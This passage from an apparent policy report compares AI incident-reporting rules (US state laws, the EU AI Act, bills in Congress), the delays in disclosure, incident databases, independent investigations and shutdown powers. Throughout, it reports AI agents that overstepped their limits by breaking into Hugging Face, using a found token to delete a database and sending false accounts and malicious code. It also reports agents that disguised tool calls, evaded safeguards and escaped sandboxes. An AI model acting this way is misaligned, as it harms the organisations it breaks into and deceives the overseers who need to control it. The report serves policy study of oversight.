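| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
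| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Illinois's SB 315 delays its requirements for safety frameworks and audits until 2028, but not its requirement to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

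The duty to report covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under it. A large developer's first fine could not exceed 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect a fine.

A report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and, in most cases, whether the developer was using the model internally. None of the three laws requires the developer to hand over a transcript or to warn the organisation that the developer's agent broke into. Members of the public can also file reports, so the student who caught the malicious code on GitHub could have filed one. However, state officials do not have to read reports from the public.

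The reports are exempt from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders have no official record of whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of the events of summer 2026.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states require a report of a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
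- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

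The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a much worse attack could fall short. If agents wiped the databases of 1,000 companies and each lost $500,000, the total would be $500 million, half the threshold. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards the total, because the laws exclude lost equity value.

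Only the deception item can apply when nobody has been harmed. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their tool calls, which could count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI could answer that these were small tests that did not make a disaster on that scale more likely. But the agents also had administrative access to a company whose files many other organisations download, which makes a large loss easier to imagine. The word "materially" in the law could support either view.

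The law does not require developers to report that a model lied to anyone other than them, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it used false accounts to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

The exemption for evaluations covers only deception that the test's designers meant to provoke. OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would falsify their records. A company might argue that any hacking test with the safety filters off invites bad behaviour, and that the exemption should therefore be read more broadly. Regulators should be wary of accepting that argument, because most of the serious cases of 2026 happened in tests.

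These laws also cover models that were never released, because coverage depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would be covered if its training passed the computing threshold, but incidents like that attack don't have to be reported because they fall below the laws' threshold of harm.

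### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the law sets no minimum value for harm to property.

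The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for the first report. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days |
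| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code gives cyberattacks their own deadline, but the Act's definition does not mention cyberattacks. A developer could argue that it does not have to report a break-in that caused none of the four results the definition lists. That argument would be weaker if the agent took personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

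The AI Act is harder to apply to unreleased models than the state laws are, because it generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so the duty to report more plausibly arises through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

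Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It will have little effect on general coding agents, which are not usually classed as high-risk.

### Laws that bind the victim

Older laws on hacking and data breaches can require a report where the AI laws do not, but they mostly place the duty on the organisation that lost the data:

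- **EU data protection:** Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
- **EU network security:** The NIS2 Directive requires many essential services and cloud providers to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours.
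- **US state laws:** Every state has a breach-notification law. Most of these laws concern stolen personal information.
- **US listed companies:** A company has four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident after deciding that it is material.
- **US critical infrastructure:** A 2022 law, CIRCIA, provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that CISA has to write.
- **Australia:** An organisation that suspects a serious data breach has up to 30 days to assess it. If serious harm is likely, it must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable.

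The GDPR, a ten-year-old privacy law, also counts accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. An agent that deletes a customer database could therefore trigger a report under the GDPR, even though California's AI law would not require one.

These duties cannot start until the victim knows something has happened. OpenAI's slow notice to Australia, for example, might have delayed the start of any Australian deadline by almost three months. None of the three state AI laws solves this problem, because they require developers to report to a state office but do not require the office to share the report.

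### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would set a much lower threshold. Developers would have to report any attempt by a model to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system, even if the attempt failed and nobody was hurt. The bill also covers stolen model weights and some dangerous abilities, such as the ability to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure.

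Once the developer knew or reasonably believed that such an event had occurred, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, or less if the danger was imminent or ongoing. The developer would also have to send supplementary reports as it learned more. Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of a report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to inform them of a supplementary report. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report ten days late could cost up to $20 million.

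The bill exempts behaviour seen in an evaluation only if it resulted solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. A developer relying on the exemption would need evidence that the last condition is met, and it often will not have any.

The bill also covers near misses, meaning events that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck, such as a third party's actions, prevented. The harm avoided must have been a serious risk to national security or public safety. This is narrower than the US agencies' October guidance, under which a near miss need only have created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

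Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who sponsors H.R. 9477, says in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) that the bill would give the government the information it needs to act quickly. If the bill passed, developers would not have to report immediately, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers. As of July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no amendments. The last recorded step was a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

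The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in July, uses the states' definition of a critical safety incident but removes some of its conditions. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights would count even if no one were killed or injured. The bill does not define "loss of control", although the term would determine much of what developers must report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. In a September article for Law360, Benedetto and Lewis (2026) still described the bill as bipartisan.

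Neither bill is in force yet. A third bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) from House Science Committee Republicans, would create only a voluntary reporting programme at NIST.

A federal standard could also take effect through state law. All three state laws allow a developer to follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rule, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it.

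### The White House demand

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on advanced AI, set up in October 2026. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by demanding that developers report such incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any damage. At its first formal meeting that month, it chose Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the federal government.

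Hoefer mentions no statute, penalty or deadline behind the demand. A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one, so the demand puts political pressure on developers but is not legally binding on its own. Developers may comply anyway, since the federal government is a large customer and can cause them problems in other ways.

A deadline of "immediately" also needs a starting point. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The delay was over two months counted from the tip, but much shorter counted from its detection. The state laws, the EU Code and the AI Incident Reporting Act all start the clock based on what the developer knows. That is fair to a developer that could not have known about an incident, but it also means that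 one with poor monitoring can leave an incident unreported for months without missing a deadline.

### Five cases under each regime

The table below shows how each law and bill would apply if it had been in force at the time and had covered the models involved. These are interpretations of the texts, not legal findings. The GitHub case is the malicious pull request that Mythos 5 sent to myNetwork during AISI's test, and the deleted database was PocketOS's.

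| Case | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Laws binding the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Arguable, under the deception item | Probably, as a serious cyberattack | Yes, for unauthorised access | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, if the agents took personal data |
| PyPI package | Probably not | Arguable, because the model entered a vendor's database | Probably, unless the evaluation exemption applies | Arguable | Possibly, for that vendor |
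| Rejected GitHub pull request | No | Probably not, because no breach resulted | Probably, because attempts count | Arguable | No |
| Customer's deleted database | No | Probably not | Arguable, because nobody had given the agent the token for that task | Probably not | Possibly, under the GDPR |
| Medicare access | Probably not | Arguable | Probably | Arguable | Yes, if serious harm was likely |

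Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when these events happened, and on this reading it did not clearly require a report for any of them. This is due more to the law's loss thresholds than to any exemption. Removing the exemption for evaluations would change little, because a report would still require a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The bill's exemption is hardest to apply to the PyPI case. Anthropic had asked the model to hack a company, so the exercise was designed to elicit hacking. But the company was fictional, and the exercise was not designed to test whether the model would attack a real one. The model's behaviour was also evidence of what it might do elsewhere, which should rule out the exemption.

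AISI, which was running the agent in the GitHub case, is not a frontier developer. The duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic, as the model's developer, once it learned enough about the incident. The attack failed because a student with no connection to either organisation spotted the code, which fits the near-miss clause. The clause might still not apply, since malware in one small project may not be a serious risk to public safety.

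At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the agent and Railway hosted the data. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, neither company would have to report the deletion unless it had also trained or substantially modified a covered model. Anthropic had trained the model, but it may have known no more about the deletion than the founder's post disclosed.

The Medicare results are the least certain, since little is public about what the agent did on the portal or what data it reached.

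The deadlines also differ considerably. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If every reporting period had started that day, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the EU Code, 27 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act and 4 August in California.

### The case for a lower threshold

The reporting period under the AI Incident Reporting Act could have started well before 20 July. The agents' use of the proxy, which responders had worked out by 27 June, looks like an attempt to get around safeguards. A report would therefore have been due by 4 July, a week before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

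An early report to the government would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target, and OpenAI reported the proxy's flaw to JFrog on 6 July without any legal duty to do so. The report would more likely have helped within OpenAI. Someone senior would probably have had to approve it, so OpenAI's security leaders, who did not yet know about the message board, might have learned of it while the report was being prepared.

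A wider reporting duty would also help investigators find patterns. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident does not. Agents at Anthropic reached outside systems in January and April, and agents at OpenAI were attacking the proxy in May. Each company could see only its own cases, and Anthropic did not find its cases until July. An official who had received reports from both might have noticed a common cause, such as impossible tasks or test networks that were not properly closed.

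Another reason to count near misses is that the damage in 2026 often depended on things the developer did not control, such as a student's suspicion or the fact that no real software used the package name Mythos 5 had registered. If the law requires reports only after serious harm, a developer that avoided such harm by luck is treated as safe. US aviation has collected confidential reports of close calls since the 1970s for much the same reason. Hoefer also cites work by GovAI, an AI governance research group, which recommends that reporting schemes for frontier AI include near misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly.

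Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to a different threshold, the amount of computing power that determines whose models the law covers. They would base coverage on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn what other people's copies have done, so Matias and Zhang want companies that deploy models to report incidents too. The PocketOS incident supports their argument, because Cursor and Railway were both closer to the deletion than Anthropic was.

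### Overload, vagueness and exposure

A low reporting threshold could produce more reports than anyone could read. Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour as part of a simulation in about 0.025% of its training episodes. At that rate, ten million episodes would produce 2,500 cases, many of which might meet the bill's wording. Officials who received thousands of harmless reports might overlook the important one, much as security staff overlook real threats among false alarms.

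This is a good reason not to require a separate report for every attempt, but it does not justify waiting until people die to require one. A law could require a prompt report whenever an agent reached an outside system without permission, used a credential it had not been given, or defeated a security boundary. Developers could report totals for failed attempts every three months, alongside the risk summaries that the state laws already require from large developers. Under that scheme, four of the five cases in the table would clearly need prompt reports. The fifth, PocketOS, would also need one if the law covered deployed products, because the agent used a token it had found.

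The AI Incident Reporting Act can fairly be called vague. It covers "behavior expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight", which could describe a sentence in a chain of thought that led to no action. It also covers abilities as well as incidents, so a developer might have to report a model for being good at finding security flaws. The bill directs Commerce to describe the reporting categories clearly and minimise ambiguity. Observable events, such as an unauthorised connection, would be easier to apply than a model's apparent intentions. The state laws are no clearer, since "materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as hard to judge.

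No regime requires a full account of an incident within 72 hours. The state laws require only a few lines at first and let the developer amend them later, while the bill allows for incomplete early reports and requires supplements. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from its May workshop, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but these rules let developers continue their analysis after the first report. OpenAI, for example, took more than a month to publish its technical report on the July attack and could not have given a full account within 72 hours. The slides also warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. This is a better objection, because a report sent to an office without technical staff will not stop an agent.

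Reports can also expose security details. A candid account of the June events would have described a flaw in JFrog's software, which other companies were also running, before JFrog could fix it. The state laws keep reports out of public records, and the bill exempts them from disclosure. But the bill requires Commerce to tell ten members of Congress about the most urgent reports and about supplementary ones, which increases the chance of a leak. Developers could send the technical details of an unfixed flaw only to the software's maker and to CISA, and give everyone else a general description.

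Companies may worry more about lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a report on what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. To address this, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, although anyone could still sue using independent evidence. Governments could use a report to respond to a danger, but not to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting rule.

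The protection from lawsuits is a reasonable trade for honest reports. The limit on regulation is harder to defend. If several reports showed that a developer kept leaving its test networks open, officials could help contain each incident but might be unable to use the reports to justify a rule requiring that developer to close the networks.

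## What developers disclose, and who investigates

The state laws cover only reports from developers to a government office. A developer can also tell the organisation its agent harmed, warn other developers, or publish an account. The harmed organisation needs to know quickly which credentials to revoke, even if nobody understands the cause yet. Other developers need enough technical detail to look for the same fault in their own tests, and the public needs an account that outsiders can check.

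### Delays in the main cases

The delays below run from the agent's action, or from its first command in the case of Hugging Face.

| Case | When the affected party heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Noticed the break-in itself, and learned who was behind it after about 9 days | 5 days (from Hugging Face), 10 days (from OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | After Anthropic confirmed them on 24 July | 30 July, at least 3 months after the earliest |
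| Claude Opus 4.6 incident in January | About 7 months or more | About 8 months |
| AISI's agents on GitHub | GitHub heard before the public did | Under 5 weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | 84 days | By September, when OpenAI apologised |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | About 11 weeks | 83 days |
| Gemini's breach of three companies in May | Unclear | About 4 months |

The Australian and Google delays need some caution because both come from the Mitiga executive's opinion piece in TechRadar, which gives no exact dates for either. For Google, the four months run until the company "confirmed" the breach, which may not be when it told the three companies. The executive also writes that the police tip went undetected for 72 days. That would put its discovery on 28 September, which fits press reports of late September.

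In the cases with known dates, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. Anthropic published the police tip about 11 days after detecting it, and its first three incidents six days after confirming them. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the day after its staff made the connection. Better monitoring could have saved months in these cases, while stricter deadlines would have saved little time. The Australian case may be different, because it isn't clear how much of the 84 days passed after OpenAI found the breach.

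The dates when governments learned of the incidents are harder to establish. Reports to California are confidential. In Australia and Philadelphia, the affected party was a public body. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Other developers seem to have learned what had happened mainly from the public announcements. Anthropic started searching its old tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It might have started almost four weeks earlier if OpenAI had privately warned it on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders worked out what agents were doing with the package proxy.

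AISI's handling of its own incident is a better model. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the institute told GitHub before publishing anything. GitHub then suspended the agent's account, helped remove what it had left behind and notified the affected users, whom AISI might have struggled to identify.

How a company classifies an incident may also affect who hears about it, because a team that treats it as a research finding may never start the procedure for warning victims. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a German-language commentary that promotes access controls, claims that OpenAI first treated one case of unauthorised communication between agents as misalignment, not as a security incident. It also claims that the case became known only when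 researchers published their findings. This is weak evidence, but OpenAI itself accepts that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories.

### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents as of 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. Manifold examined the disclosures and found that companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose an incident. They fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

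The missing version numbers matter because a newer version can behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, for example, Mythos 5 often tried to escape its sandbox, while Mythos 5.1 never did. A customer who read only that "a Mythos model" had escaped could not tell whether the report applied to the version they use.

Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the software company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He also thinks the right delay depends on the kind of incident and how long the company needs to fix its weaknesses. But the median is a poor measure of how promptly companies disclose incidents, because it includes the time before they discovered them. It is also probably too low for recent cases, because slower disclosures have yet to appear. An incident from September 2026 could be in the ledger only if someone disclosed it within about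 two months.

Public incidents are not a representative sample of all incidents. Some became public because a developer searched its records and chose to publish, others because a customer complained or a journalist found out, as with the hijacked German wiki. A company that never checks its logs will add nothing to the public record and look safer than one that checks them. The cases are also not independent, since Anthropic's four incidents all came from environments built by the same partner.

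Manifold benefits commercially if incidents look frequent and badly explained. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but deciding whether a company has "fully" explained a cause requires judgement. The ledger is useful evidence that public accounts leave out basic facts, but it can't show how often agents misbehave or which developer is safest.

### Other incident databases

Other counts differ mainly because their compilers are counting different things.

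| Compiler | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 since 2022 | Autonomous agents, including deletions, intrusions and interference with shutdown |
| METR | 44, published in May 2026 | Agents at major developers that deliberately acted against their users' intentions |
| Manifold Security | 59 from July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend |
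| PointGuard AI | Nearly 80 by February 2026 | AI security incidents generally, including prompt injection and demonstrated flaws |

The Vienna figure comes from ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The article also mentions an OpenAI disclosure of 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A database could reasonably record these as one incident or as 53, and recording 53 would nearly double Manifold's total. METR's count is of a different kind because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information.

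The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, is much broader than any of these. It covers harm from all kinds of AI systems, including driverless cars and faked videos. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event. The database is useful for learning that something happened, but it relies heavily on press coverage and so has the gaps that Manifold found. PointGuard AI (2026), another security vendor, lists it as a source for its own tracker, so adding the two totals would count some incidents twice. PointGuard also claims in its press release that more than half of its incidents occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, but it published the release on 18 February, before those 90 days had passed.

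Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each event a permanent number and supports each record with a source and an exact quotation. It resembles the CVE system, which assigns standard identifiers to known software flaws. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE reports are a decent model for incident disclosures, though not a perfect match. A CVE entry usually describes a flaw in particular versions of a program, which users can fix by updating. An agent may behave badly in one run and well in the next, so a comparable entry would also need to include the agent's instructions and the conditions of the run.

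### The investigation at OpenAI

An incident database can include only what companies disclose, and companies usually investigate their own incidents. According to The Decoder, METR proposed on 28 July that developers log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

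METR says outside investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, someone would also remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed to much narrower terms with OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The terms excluded the role of training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response.

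The investigators interviewed nine researchers and read transcripts, but they could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so their findings depended heavily on which data OpenAI provided. OpenAI at first offered two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way would not reliably show how many agents had stayed out of the attack. OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the message board. The team revised its report significantly because of the extra data.

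OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention. One of those redactions covers how the internal model was trained and used, which is closely related to the question of cause.

METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that concern that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have this concern.

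### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's terms at Anthropic have changed considerably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

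On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the details. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

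Most other evaluators will get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

METR is also investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but had published no findings by early November. Its two publications of 5 November are about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the incident investigation.

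Even so, the two publications give some idea of what wide access can and can't achieve. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish that disagreement.

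Readers, however, can do little to check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026, in Spanish) reports. METR's assessment began before the October arrangement, so it is not a fair test of the newer promise to keep redactions narrow.

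Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator (an outside reviewer that works inside the developer) and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic also lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs.

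### The demand for an accident investigator

Critics of the OpenAI investigation argued that it should not be called independent, because the company had defined its scope and could redact the report. Some wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. They also wanted a law requiring companies to submit to such investigations when an incident was severe enough.

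The NTSB investigates air accidents whether or not the airline agrees. It decides what to examine and can subpoena evidence. It publishes a probable cause and recommendations that other bodies may act on, but it cannot fine anyone. AI companies already face investigators with legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry, according to Tom's Guide, and ITWeb reports that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. But enforcement agencies look mainly for broken laws, while accident investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident. A company facing an enforcement agency therefore has good reason to say as little as possible.

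The companies' main objection is confidentiality. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives Anthropic's progress would harm it commercially and help others go faster, making the risks worse.

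That concern is reasonable for training methods but applies much less to what an agent did to a stranger's server. Aviation law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, but the agency publishes the parts of the transcript that are relevant to the accident. An investigator of AI incidents could similarly see everything and publish only what supports its findings.

The compromise is harder to apply to root causes, because the evidence needed to establish them is often the secret information itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on experts' private judgement. She worked on the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity. In her view, the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to have settled standards that outsiders could "audit" companies against, and such standards can't develop if the evidence stays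 hidden. An investigator's finding about the cause would therefore be less certain than an engineer's finding about a broken part, and other researchers would need enough of the evidence to challenge it.

Liability is another obstacle. Mondaq's legal commentary suggests that computer-trespass laws may be relevant to both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and that breaking a platform's terms could lead to a contract claim. US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers' reports similar protection.

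The hardest objection to answer is that few people have the necessary expertise. Three people investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and they had to rely on one of the models involved to read the transcripts. METR has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a new agency would need to recruit from the same small field. The NTSB eases this problem by bringing in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, who work under its direction. An agency investigating AI incidents could borrow specialists from METR or a rival developer, but the rival's staff might see trade secrets. A small office with legal powers and outside experts on contract seems more realistic for now than a full agency.

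### Agents beyond the frontier developers

If only frontier developers had to report incidents, even a strong investigator would miss many of them, particularly those involving open models that other people run. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

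Wider coverage would bring in companies with fewer staff and less information to report. A small business whose agent deletes a folder may not have a transcript or know the model's exact version. Matias and Zhang accept that reporting is a burden, and argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure to reduce the burden, along with strict standards for declaring conflicts of interest. They also call for common standards for reporting incidents and analyzing them later, because reports from different companies would otherwise be hard to compare.

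Each party could investigate the part of an incident it can see. A Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that developers know what an agent wrote and requested, but only the company using the agent can see what those requests did. In the PocketOS incident, for example, the founder and Railway could describe the deletion and recovery, Cursor could supply the harness settings, and Anthropic could say whether the same model had done something similar elsewhere.

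### The contents of a useful public report

Eurasia Review proposes a common format for near misses that would cover the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Enkrypt AI's registry also records what the agent could reach and whether a safeguard worked. With the details that Manifold found missing, a public report would need these fields:

| Field | What to include |
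|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model and version, harness, instructions and reasoning settings |
| Assignment | What the operator asked for and what access it gave |
| Boundary | Which limit the agent crossed, and whether it was technical, written or only implied |
| Actions and reach | What the agent did, and what else its access would have allowed |
| Safeguards | Which ones were in place and which worked |
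| Effects | Who was affected, how the operator contained the incident and what still needs cleaning up |
| Dates | The first action, detection and containment, and when the victim, any government, other developers and the public heard |
| Cause | The best explanation, the evidence for it and how certain it is |
| Investigation | Who investigated, what they could not see and whether the company redacted anything important |

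A company could publish most of this within days and add the cause later. It should leave out details of unfixed flaws and the names of victims who haven't agreed to be named, but say that it has left something out. It could give an unreleased model with no public name a permanent label, so that readers would recognise the model in a later report.

The dates would be among the easiest fields to fill in. For the Philadelphia tip, they would be 18 July for the action, about 28 September for its detection, early October for notifying the police and 9 October for informing the public.

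## Government power to order a shutdown

A stop order would require a developer to switch off a model. An accident investigator could only establish why an agent attacked a company and recommend changes. As of early December 2026, the United States had no law written specifically to allow such orders, although a bill was before Congress and California's governor was proposing a state power. The European Commission has had the power to restrict models on the EU market since August. In June, a US export rule had much the same effect as a stop order.

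### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who is also behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. However, the copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the bill's drafters probably did not have that attack in mind.

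The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it:

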